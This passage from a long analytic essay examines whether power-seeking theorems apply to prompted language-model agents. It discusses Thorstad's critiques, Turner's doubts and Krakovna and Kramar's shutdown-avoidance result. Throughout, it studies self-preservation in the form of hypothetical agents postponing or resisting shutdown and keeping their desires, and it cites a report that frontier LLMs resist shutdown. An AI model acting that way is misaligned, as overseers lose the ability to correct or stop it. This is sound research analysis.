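A reward function is a list of numbers, so swapping two entries has an obvious meaning. Text has no natural equivalent, and shuffling the words of a sentence usually produces nonsense. The office example avoids this problem by allowing swaps only between office names. But someone has to choose which words can be swapped, and a different choice gives different orbits and possibly a different result.

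The theory doesn't need every permutation. In a comment on Turner and Tadepalli's announcement of the paper, paulom reported that the parts used in *Natural Abstraction* work just as well with any subgroup of permutations, meaning a set that includes every combination and reversal of its members. Someone studying prompts could therefore use only the permutations that make sense for them. The conclusion would then apply to most prompts within each smaller family related by those permutations.

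Some swaps will still produce meaningless prompts. "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday" makes sense if Lisbon is swapped with Porto, but not if Lisbon is swapped with Tuesday. A modeller can leave the meaningless prompt out of Θ, but the swap that produces it then breaks condition 2 and can't count towards n.

Sensible prompts can also make the theorem fail. Suppose the same agent is given "Switch off the printer", "Switch off the scanner" and "Switch off the heating". It can do all three before six, so all three favour A and no swap among them leads to B. Like the all-zero reward function, this family of prompts makes the theorem fail for any Θ that includes it. We can restrict Θ to state the theorem for prompts that people really write, but only after removing every family like this one.

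Prompts that ask an agent to use as few resources as possible are another exception. Turner considered a player of the strategy game *StarCraft II* whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If every weight is negative, the player learns to throw its resources away, after which losing doesn't affect its reward. Permuting the weights doesn't change this, since they are all still negative. Likewise, swapping "memory" and "disk space" in the prompt "use as little memory and disk space as you can" doesn't create a reason to acquire either.

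Designers can build some symmetry into an agent. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (2020) describes an agent that receives goals in language. Its learned reward function evaluates each object in a scene separately and then checks whether any of them satisfies the goal, so the order in which the objects are listed doesn't matter. This symmetry is narrower than the theorem would need, because it doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue a red ball as readily as a blue one when the instruction changes.

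### From a training process to one trained model

In the 2022 paper's account of learning agents, f(B | θ) is the probability that training on the reward function θ yields a policy that ends up in B. Training can produce different policies, and the same policy may act differently from one run to the next. With prompts, the model's weights are already fixed, so the randomness behind f(B | prompt) comes only from the model's random choices and events in its environment.

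*A Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning-Based Path Planning Algorithm for Modular Self-Reconfigurable Satellites* (2025) sets out reinforcement learning's standard formal description of the second case, the goal-conditioned policy. The policy takes a state and a goal as input and gives a probability for each action. Training maximises the expected reward across a distribution of goals, so a policy can do well in training and still perform poorly on goals that rarely came up. Switching it from a common goal to a rare one may therefore fail.

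A training process can be retargetable without producing a model that prompts can retarget, and the reverse is also possible. A company could use the same algorithm to train one robot to clean and another to cook, even if neither robot could take instructions. A developer could also train a model once, on a fixed reward, and get one that prompts can redirect in many ways.

The counting argument carries over without change because it doesn't depend on where f comes from, but the conditions need to be checked again. For a rule determined by expected utility, theorem A.13 guarantees them whenever the options have the right symmetry, because such a rule doesn't depend on what the outcomes are called. A language model's behavior does depend on names, so it may respond quite differently to a request for the payroll files than to a request for the lunch menu, even if the two are equally easy to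 fetch.

Turner's criterion for training processes allows some unevenness of this kind. Suppose B contains several copies of A. If a reward function leads to A with some probability, the function obtained by swapping A with one of its copies must lead to that copy with at least the same probability. The process can therefore be biased, but only towards B. If this holds for each copy and for a set of reward functions closed under permutation, most of those functions produce policies that go to B.

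Turner worked through a small case with three actions, each leading to a different outcome, and a reward on only one of them. A simple learning algorithm that tries actions for 100 steps will almost certainly find the reward. When it doesn't, it is equally likely to settle on either of the other two actions. The criterion holds here, so across the three possible placements of the reward, the algorithm is twice as likely to end up in a given pair of outcomes as in the third. The criterion fails if there are a trillion actions and only two of them lead to one of the outcomes, because the algorithm will hardly ever find that outcome, even if the reward is moved there.

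A version of the criterion for prompts would compare f(A | prompt) with the probability of A's copy under the swapped prompt. The agent in the table fails this test because it shuts down on time in 95 per cent of runs under the north prompt but postpones in only 80 per cent under the south prompt. It still meets the conditions of definition 3.5, which require only that the swapped prompt make B more likely than A. The criterion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for meeting the definition, and someone who can measure the agent's behaviour directly doesn't need it.

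Retargetability is also easier to test with prompts. Turner suggested testing how retargetable a training process is by varying its reward in simulated environments, which requires training again each time. With a trained model, a researcher can change one word of the prompt and run the model again.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* shows how to apply the theorem to a new set of parameters by checking the three conditions one by one. Its Θ is the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Condition 2 holds because the swaps affect only states that the agent never visited in training, so the swapped goals fit its training behaviour equally well. No such argument is available for prompts, so we would have to observe whether people would write a swapped prompt (how often they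 would write it is a separate question) and whether it changes the model's choice between A and B.

### Prompts that restrict the means

Many prompts specify how to do a job as well as what to achieve. "Open the file, copy the third column and send it to me" leaves little room for instrumental reasoning. Turner showed that in a world without chance, the tendency to seek power disappears if a goal can give a separate value to every sequence of actions and observations, because swapping those values turns each goal that favours staying alive into one that favours dying. The case for applying the theorem is therefore strongest for prompts that describe a result and leave the method to the agent.

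Other prompts specify a result but rule out certain ways of getting it. If all four office prompts end with "and leave the shutdown schedule alone", an obedient agent favours A under each. Swapping office names doesn't retarget such an agent from A to B, so the theorem still holds but predicts nothing for prompts with that ending.

In the discussion of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, the commenter who imagined a new utility function in each session doubted that such instructions would be enough. An instruction about shutdown might stop a model from resisting shutdown but not from reporting its user to the government, and nobody can list every unwanted act in advance. Another participant replied that developers could tell the model never to do anything its creators would disapprove of if they were fully informed, and to put this general constraint ahead of the user's request.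 This participant thought that the worst long-term instrumental goals become fairly manageable if models obey constraints written in plain language.

The office example shows how far apart these positions are. Suppose that each prompt names one of the four offices and forbids one of five actions: editing the schedule or one of four actions irrelevant to the task. Of the 20 possible prompts, an obedient agent lets the shutdown happen under the five that ask for the north report and the three that ask for another report but forbid editing the schedule. It postpones the shutdown under the other 12. So when the forbidden action can vary freely, most prompts still favour postponing. Theorem 3.6 doesn't give this result through swaps of offices and forbidden actions, because no such swap turns all eight prompts that favour allowing the shutdown into ones that favour postponing it. A general constraint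 doesn't list actions that could be permuted. If the model understands that its creators would object to its postponing the shutdown, and obeys, every prompt favours allowing it.

The effect of a constraint can also depend on where it appears. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) than when it was in the user's message. The parameter therefore has to be everything the model is given, including the position of each instruction, because moving the same words may change whether a prompt counts as one that leads to power-seeking.

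## The case that the theorem does not predict what agents will do

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the conclusion people draw from the power-seeking theorems, that advanced AI agents are likely to seek power over humanity, but he doesn't challenge the proofs. He raised five challenges to such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and rebuilt the case around three in a June 2026 paper.

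Both papers focus on the 2021 model, with its optimal agents and eight-state world. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad says only that many of the remarks "should generalize" to later theorems that extend it. We have to check whether each challenge does, because the 2022 theorem doesn't need an optimal agent and a prompt is a different kind of parameter from a reward function.

### Three claims about instrumental goals

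Thorstad splits the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims and adds a third:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

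According to Thorstad, the argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival needs the third claim, because the other two don't establish how much power an agent would seek. Almost nobody seeks control over all of humanity, partly because they expect to fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

The bank robbery example, which separates the first two claims, is a weaker objection to the 2021 model than it seems. In that model, the reward function represents everything the agent cares about, including any scruples about robbing banks, so an optimal agent will do whatever is most useful to it, all things considered.

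The 2022 theorem starts from assumptions about behaviour, so applying it requires showing that permuting the goal changes what the agent does. This may not hold for a prompted model, because training may have given it goals other than the one in the prompt. Thorstad's distinction therefore matters more for prompts than for the model he was criticising.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

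Thorstad calls his first challenge *premise shifting*. He thinks the 2021 results most naturally support Shutdown Avoidance, his name for the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity if achieved will probably resist being switched off. This claim would answer the objection that we could always switch off a dangerous system. But it assumes that the agent has dangerous goals, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about whether agents will have them.

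In their 2021 paper, Turner's group conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments that could support this conjecture.

One argument is that agents want to keep their options open, and taking everything is the best way to do so. Thorstad replies that people also value having options but don't usually cause catastrophes to keep them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even close off some options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

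The other is that the theorems show agents seeking power, and power over people is the dangerous kind. Here the answer depends on what the word means in the model. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

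In the eight-state world, if each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right-hand doorway has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two states. In Thorstad's example, we instead know that the reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for each inner state on the left and 1 for each inner state on the right. Shutdown now has a POWER of 3, the left doorway 2 and the right doorway 1, so an agent that shuts itself down is seeking POWER.

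Thorstad pointed out in 2024 that the theorems are compatible with an agent that seeks power by switching itself off. POWER measures how well placed the agent is to get what it values, which could be saving whales or drinking green tea. It measures control over people only if the agent needs that control to get what it values.

He also argues that an agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned only in a trivial sense. To threaten humanity, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that this harm no longer mattered in comparison. The theorems don't show that either kind of agent is likely.

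Defenders can fairly answer that Turner's group labelled the resource claim a conjecture, and that an agent that resists shutdown is a safety problem even if it does not seek to rule anyone. They can also apply the 2022 theorem to human disempowerment itself. A and B can be any two sets of outcomes, so B can contain every outcome in which the agent controls humanity. If the agent is retargetable from A to B, then most parameters in each orbit favour B or leave the agent indifferent between A and B.

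However, the defender then has to show that the goals in question can move an agent into B, which is harder for ordinary prompts. In the office example, getting the south report required one change to a server's schedule and gave the agent one more night. None of the four reports required control over anybody. Premise shifting therefore still applies to retargetable agents, and it is probably stronger for prompts because most things people ask for need little power.

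### Dreamland

A second challenge, *threat durability*, is that a danger matters much less if there is an easy way to remove it. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state in the eight-state world with a large network called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in this network in one step but can never leave Dreamland. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

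If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that favoured the rooms over shutdown now favours Dreamland over the rooms. For example, Dreamland might have 96 states, with the agent able to rest in any of them, while the two rooms have four inner states between them. If all the rewards are different, the highest reward among these 100 states is in Dreamland in 96 per cent of each orbit. In those cases, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will go to Dreamland and stay there.

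Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Anyone who accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland must also accept that telling agents about Dreamland is an easy fix. Anyone who thinks a sophisticated agent would see that the states are nearly all alike, and value them alike, can no longer use the method of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the second response.

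The most direct defence of the theorem is that Dreamland changes the environment and leaves the theorem true. Thorstad himself uses the theorem to work out where the agents would go. The theorem describes what most reward functions favour in a given environment, so what they favour can change when the environment does. This defence answers anyone who thinks Dreamland is a counterexample, but it doesn't address Thorstad's question of whether the result identifies a lasting danger.

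Defenders can answer that question better by accepting the second horn and keeping the counting method. An agent that wants paperclips doesn't care whether it has counted 400 sheep or 401. If we permute the weights of the features that goals refer to, instead of the rewards of complete states, the 96 sheep-counting states together count as one option, or as none if no goal mentions sheep. The counting method then still works without giving Dreamland an advantage.

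A defender who gives this reply must treat the outcomes outside Dreamland in the same way, and can no longer point to the huge number of states a running agent could reach. In the earlier *Montezuma's Revenge* example, a reward for kinds of items reduced an enormous factor to 3.

Dreamland fails as a fix for the office agent. Suppose the company lets the agent spend the night after shutdown in a sandbox where it can count sheep in a thousand ways. None of the four prompts is about sheep, so the agent still postpones shutdown under three of them. Replacing "south" with "a count of 412 sheep" would give a prompt that favours the sandbox, but Θ contains no such prompt. Dreamland affects the theorem's conclusion only when the set of goals includes goals about Dreamland.

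Other fixes could still work. Thorstad suggested one while discussing an older model of power-seeking by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The agent would estimate the probability that humans would judge an act non-catastrophic, and ignore any act whose probability fell below a threshold. If a prompted agent did this reliably, no prompt could move it into an outcome that required such an act, and the theorem would not apply to those outcomes. Neither Dreamland nor the theorem helps show whether developers can train an agent to do this reliably.

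### The old lady and the permuted values

Thorstad's third challenge, which he calls *motivational inertness*, is that we cannot directly infer how an agent will act under its own values from how it would act if those values were permuted. The agent that values shutdown at 3 will shut down, even though most permutations of its values would lead it to stay on.

In 2024 Thorstad considered two readings of the claim about "most" permutations. On the internal reading, it describes a fixed agent that is unsure about its reward. But the agent already accounts for this uncertainty when it maximises expected reward, so it has no separate reason to worry about permutations. On the external reading, the claim is that the designers or the environment could easily have been different, and would then have given the agent something like the permuted reward. In Thorstad's 2026 version of the external reading,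 an agent that is willing to shut down is lucky, because it could easily have had other values.

Thorstad illustrates his doubt by imagining that he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her. Thorstad accepts that he might have become such a person with different parents, genes and upbringing, but he denies that this could *easily* have happened.

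Suppose he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500. Helping would then be best in only a quarter of the arrangements, and with nine possible crimes, in only a tenth. But the longer list of crimes makes him hardly any more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks an AI system with reasonable training and a moderate ability to learn morality would be in the same position.

Defenders can reply that the count is meant for an observer who knows little about the agent's values, and that the example is persuasive partly because we know a lot about how people acquire theirs. The dispute is over whether training gives an AI system equally stable values. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. He cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, and says that anyone who thinks the systems won't act on those judgements must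 argue for it. But the prediction that they will also needs an argument, and the comparison with a decent person isn't a strong one.

Moving from rewards to prompts weakens this challenge more than the others. When an agent has one fixed set of values, the permuted values are only hypothetical. But one user may ask a language model for the north report at noon, and another may ask it for the south report a minute later. Both prompts and the behaviour that follows them are real. The agent's goal changes whenever someone types a new instruction, so we don't have to ask how easily the agent could have turned out differently.

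The example of the old lady is still relevant, though. If someone told Thorstad to rob her, he would refuse, because the request would change his task but not his scruples. If a model has similar scruples, replacing "help" with "rob" in its prompt doesn't move it from helping her to robbing her. The model isn't retargetable between those two outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The same model might still be retargetable toward much less serious wrongs, such as postponing a shutdown to finish a report. Its scruples could be strong enough to prevent robbery but not such a delay. Prompts could then produce minor power-seeking across most of an orbit but no catastrophic power-seeking.

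Thorstad also raises a "wise fool" problem in the 2024 paper. In theorems like these, agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but they are modelled with simple tools that give each state a reward. Thorstad thinks a more sophisticated agent could consider reasons for and against shutting down. He also quotes the 2022 paper's speculation that different training rewards would instil different internal goals, and objects that this goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved and covers only agents trained by reinforcement learning. Both are fair criticisms of that speculation. But theorem 3.6 makes no assumption about how an agent thinks, and an agent that reasons carefully about shutdown can meet its conditions as long as changing the goal changes the agent's conclusion.

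### Goals that somebody chose

In a 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects to the theorems' "designer neutrality", meaning that they assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems. Thorstad argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, and that a result that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

A forum user called CarolusRenniusVitellius had already made this objection with a worked example in the comments on *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), markov's list of new articles on a question-and-answer site about AI safety. In the example, an agent plays a game of up to T steps, and at each step it either ends the game or continues. Each possible reward function rewards the agent only for ending the game at one particular step.

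Suppose T is a million. At step 436, the agent does better by continuing under 999,564 of the million reward functions. But a designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can write the reward function that rewards stopping there, however many others there are. The commenter's main real example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Its purpose is to make the parameters that people like more probable than the rest.

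The commenter also pointed out that adding a few atoms to a room vastly increases the number of its possible states, and nobody expects an agent to prefer the room with more atoms for that reason. This is close to the point of Dreamland, which is that a selection process that anyone would really use shouldn't favour a group of outcomes just because the group is larger.

Jannes Elstner, who had written the site's article on the theorems, replied that the parameter belongs to the training procedure, not the agent. But Elstner agreed that Turner's theorems describe what happens when we select from a collection of agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent will seek power. Elstner and CarolusRenniusVitellius both thought that *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* better supports the stronger claim, because it counts only goals that fit the agent's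 training. CarolusRenniusVitellius still had a reservation, because that result also depends on a count. If training favours some of the compatible goals over others, the count no longer shows which goals are likely.

Early versions of the theory explicitly relied on an assumption about how reward functions are distributed. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, proved results for a "neutral" class of distributions over reward functions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains that the theorems generally required each state's reward to be drawn independently from the same distribution, which wouldn't be true of realistic tasks. A note from July 2021 adds that the theorems no longer needed this assumption. Counting within orbits had removed it from the proof, but interpreting the count as a probability still requires it.

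The objection holds for any single prompt. If a user tells a competent and obedient agent to stop at step 436, it will stop there. But if a million users each asked the agent to stop at a different step, nearly all of their prompts would favour continuing past step 436, even though every user chose a goal deliberately. If half of all users instead wanted the game to end at once, the count would be badly wrong about how often the agent continued. So the objection doesn't show that prompted agents will avoid power-seeking, but it does show that the count can't predict how often they will seek power without information about what people ask for.

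### Turner's own doubts

Turner has been one of the harshest critics of his own theorems, beginning with an assumption about reward. In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues assumed that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and said that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess. Turner later decided that the assumption was usually a mistake. He argued that in modern training methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that the trained network doesn't have to represent the reward internally or try to get more of it.

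When Alex Turner announced the 2022 paper on the Alignment Forum, he called optimal policies a "red herring" for alignment. He said that the first paper made the mistake about reward "super strongly" and that the 2022 paper made it to a lesser degree. At that point he still thought the 2022 paper might apply to realistic agents and training processes. In his May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he likewise wrote that the 2022 paper treated reward functions more realistically.

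Turner was more critical in a forum discussion of *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, where he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. He supported his criticism with an experiment in which a network learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner during training. A vast number of goals would have fitted this training equally well, and most of them would not lead the mouse to that corner in a new maze. But the trained mouse tended to go there, and to look for cheese once it had arrived. Turner had predicted this by asking which behaviour the training had reinforced, whereas a random choice among compatible goals would have made it very unlikely.

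In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, published on 5 March 2024, Turner (2024) argues against the claim that more goals are compatible with scheming (hiding one's real goals during training) than with honesty, so AI systems will probably scheme. In a footnote, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and gives the 2021 and 2022 papers as his two examples.

His main evidence was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets most of the others wrong. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks trained this way can solve them. The count is misleading because it gives equal weight to every function that fits, while training favors some of these functions over others.

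Several commenters disagreed with *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, and one said that the researchers usually associated with counting arguments don't endorse counting functions. Turner's essay reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, said he counted a network's parameter settings instead. This may defend the argument about scheming, but it doesn't help the power-seeking theorems, because they count every member of an orbit equally.

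Other commenters defended the idea that AI systems can pursue reward. One said that programs that search ahead through possible moves, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, optimise reward directly. Turner denied this. Another argued that if a system would be dangerous when its training worked perfectly, we shouldn't expect flaws in the training to make it safe, and compared that expectation to hoping that a rocket will reach the Moon because of the errors in our equations.

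A further comment raised the possibility of training a powerful system on outcomes in a rich environment for a very long time, until it learned to pursue specific results in all kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He did not think it would obviously lead to disaster, but considered it more dangerous than ordinary language-model training.

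These doubts mostly concern the goals that a system acquires through training. The mistake about reward and the failure of the count in the addition example don't apply directly to prompts, because a prompt is not a reward and training doesn't choose which prompt a user will type. But a count is still a poor guide when some process favours certain members over others, and people's needs and habits favour some prompts over others.

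In the same 2024 essay, Turner says he sees no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. But the first real worry he lists is that people will turn models into agents and instruct them to complete large-scale projects. He doesn't base this worry on a count of possible goals. In a later addition to an old forum thread, he wrote that the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan using an internal utility function, though not for optimal policies for a reward function. A language model that takes a large project from its prompt and plans how to complete it may fit that description better than the reward-maximising agents of 2021.

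## The case for power-seeking under added assumptions about goals

A count over every possible goal doesn't show which ones a real agent is likely to have. Some researchers have tried to repair the argument by adding assumptions about which goals are likely. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind count only the goals that fit what an agent did in training. They show that most of these goals still lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

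### Goals that fit the training

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end, so the agent's behaviour fit the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level equally well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

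Both goals are in Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set, because the agent's actions on the old levels were best under each. Many stranger goals are in the set too, because we can't tell from the agent's behaviour on those levels how it values situations that arise only on new ones.

### Swapping the reward for shutdown

The trained agent now faces a new state, where one action is certain to shut it down and the others lead elsewhere. Some of the states it can reach are *recurrent*, meaning it can keep returning to them forever. No reward is negative, and the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

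Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state s, if the agent goes there and keeps returning. V is a discounted count, so a visit at step t counts as γ^(t−1). The proof needs V to be greater than 1, and then has two steps:

1. Suppose shutting down is optimal. Its reward must then be at least V times the reward of s, because the agent could have gone to s instead. Since V is greater than 1, shutdown has a higher reward than s.
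2. Swap the two rewards. Returning to s now earns at least V times the higher reward, while shutting down earns the lower reward once. Shutting down is no longer optimal.

(The exception is a goal under which shutdown and everything else within reach are worth nothing, which leaves the agent indifferent.)

Each recurrent state with V above 1 provides one such swap. After a swap with s, that state is worth more than any of the others, so swaps with different states produce different goals. If there are n of these states, theorem 3.6 applies with factor n, and at least n/(n+1) of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

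### How patient the agent must be

V depends on how far away the state is and on how much the agent cares about later rewards. If the agent reaches a state at step k and stays there, then

V = γ^(k−1) + γ^k + γ^(k+1) + … = γ^(k−1)/(1−γ)

This is greater than 1 when γ^(k−1) is greater than 1−γ. The table shows roughly what that requires.

| Step at which the agent arrives | γ must be above |
|---|---|
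| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

The condition is harder to meet if the agent can't stay where it arrives. If it arrives at step 10 and can return only every fifth step after that, γ must be above about 0.903.

Suppose a corridor leads away from the new state, with one room at each step, and the agent can stay in any room. With γ at 0.5, only the first room qualifies, so the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown is one half. A short-sighted agent may therefore show no tendency to avoid shutdown. With γ at 0.825, the first ten rooms qualify and the share is at least 10/11, or 91 per cent. With γ at 0.9, the first 22 rooms qualify and the share is at least 96 per cent. A prompt rarely specifies a discount rate, so anyone applying this result to a language model would have to infer from the model's behaviour how much it discounts distant results.

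### What the proof takes for granted

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

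The argument depends mostly on the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals compatible with its training, and Turner's maze experiment is evidence against that assumption. Krakovna has replied that the set of compatible goals is meant to predict only an agent's tendency to seek power, not everything it does in a new setting. This describes the theorem fairly, but training may favour compatible goals that accept shutdown.

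The last assumption ensures that the swaps involve only states that the agent never saw. It rules out moves from new states to training states, but the proof seems to need moves in the other direction ruled out as well. For example, a door in the training area might lead to the new states, and the agent might never have opened it. Under a goal that gives shutdown 10 and a distant room 1, the door may not be worth opening. After the swap, the room gives 10 on every visit, and an agent with that goal would have gone through the door, so the swapped goal doesn't fit the agent's behavior in training. CoinRun avoids this problem because no move on an old level can take the player to a new one.

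The argument also assumes that shutdown is rewarded only once, whereas in the 2021 model it is rewarded at every later step. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 3 per step, a room ten steps away gives 2 per step, and γ is 0.9. Shutting down is then worth 30 in total and going to the room about 7.7. Swapping the two rewards changes the totals to 20 and about 11.6, so the agent still shuts down. It would go to the room only if γ were above about 0.956. Which version is more realistic depends on whether the goal concerns the world after the agent is off, as it could if the goal is to have a report delivered, since the report stays delivered after shutdown.

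### Is a vague prompt like training data?

A vague prompt also leaves several goals open. Suppose a manager tells the office agent from the earlier example to "get me the regional report" without naming a region. The request has four possible readings, and three of them require the agent to keep running past six. If the agent were equally likely to adopt any of the four, it would postpone its shutdown three times out of four.

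But a capable agent wouldn't choose a reading at random. It could see that only the north report was ready and guess that the manager meant that one, or it could ask. Thorstad contrasts language models with a simpler agent that had learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, the model rejected it because the game rewards opened chests and hoarding keys would be counterproductive. He accepts that goals can still go wrong in new settings, but expects this to happen less as systems train on a wider range of material.

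Omissions from a prompt also differ from gaps in the training data, which leave the values of new states completely open. The manager's message doesn't mention log files, but nobody would take it to mean that a particular log file might be worth more than the report. The wording rules out that reading without any test of what would have been optimal. Other readings are merely strained, and the wording counts against them less strongly.

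Finally, the swap argument relies on rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly, and a user usually wants a report once. If the agent can collect the reward only once, V can't exceed 1, however patient the agent is. The office agent has a different reason to postpone its shutdown. Once it is off, it can't reach three of the reports.

The comparison is therefore useful mainly as a warning that an agent may settle an open question in a way its user didn't expect. The share n/(n+1) doesn't apply to the readings of a prompt. Krakovna has said that the result assumes ordinary reinforcement learning and isn't meant for language models, though some version of it might hold for fine-tuned models.

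### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow leaves out training and asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if its desires were drawn at random. A desire function gives each possible world a number for how well that world satisfies Sia. A world here is a complete history of everything, including times when Sia no longer exists.

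The draw is random in the sense that every world has the same expected value, and a world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that figure as below it. How much Sia values any world is also independent of how much it values the others.

In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing power and the other is dancing. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetrical around the same average. Because the weights add up to zero, the difference is symmetrical around zero.

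Biases appear when there are more options or more steps, and Gallow finds three of them.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If its desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected utility of an act that is sure to lead to one world varies as much as the value of that world. The expected utility of an act that is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds is the average of their values, so its spread is half as wide. The act with the wider spread is more likely to be the best option (and also the worst). In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

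Sia also leans towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered one prize a day in a game that ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires for them come from the same distribution, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits 90 per cent of the time. Krakovna and Kramar's formula gives the same share when n is 9.

Sia's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible worlds, so if its values for all three come from the same distribution, it will choose to keep them two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't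 thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. Gallow's calculation assumes that Sia judges the change by the desires it has beforehand.

### Why Gallow thinks the biases are weak

A bias in this sense only makes an act more likely than it would be if Sia chose among its options with equal probability. Gallow compares it to people's liking for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. He also proves a lower limit on the probability of each act. If there are three acts and they lead to entirely different worlds, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one. With four such acts, the chance is at least 12.5 per cent each.

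The biases don't always favour survival either. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option straight away, while many begin by pulling the trigger, so Sia will probably play. Gallow adds that Sia may leave more to chance by improving its own mind, because it can't foresee what it would choose afterwards, or by trying to wipe out humanity, because the outcome would depend on how people responded.

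The roulette example is awkward for anyone who equates having options with staying alive. But it also shows how strange these desires are, since Sia is no more averse to worlds in which it dies than to any others, and we can't infer how it feels about one game from how it feels about an almost identical one.

### When similar worlds have similar value

Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, and readers objected to this independence because an agent that likes one world will probably like others that closely resemble it. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds with the same number of paperclips about equally.

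One reader built an example to show that the result about pairs of acts misses the point. Sia has a million steps to alter a world described by 1,000 numbers, and an ordinary edit changes one number by 0.01. If Sia spends the first step improving its technology, every later edit is ten times as large. Gallow proved that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but the reader argued that almost all the best plans would begin by improving the technology.

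Gallow replied that two biases work against each other in such cases. More plans begin with a step that opens up choices, but these plans also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then removed both biases by assuming a fully predictable world and keeping the number of available actions the same.

The reader's conclusion still needs an assumption about desires. If Sia values each history independently of the others, technology has no advantage, because just as many histories follow from any other first step. But if Sia gives similar values to nearby worlds, technology helps, because larger edits let Sia reach distant worlds, and the best of a wide range is usually better than the best of a narrow one. So whether Sia seeks power in a given world depends on whether its values vary smoothly.

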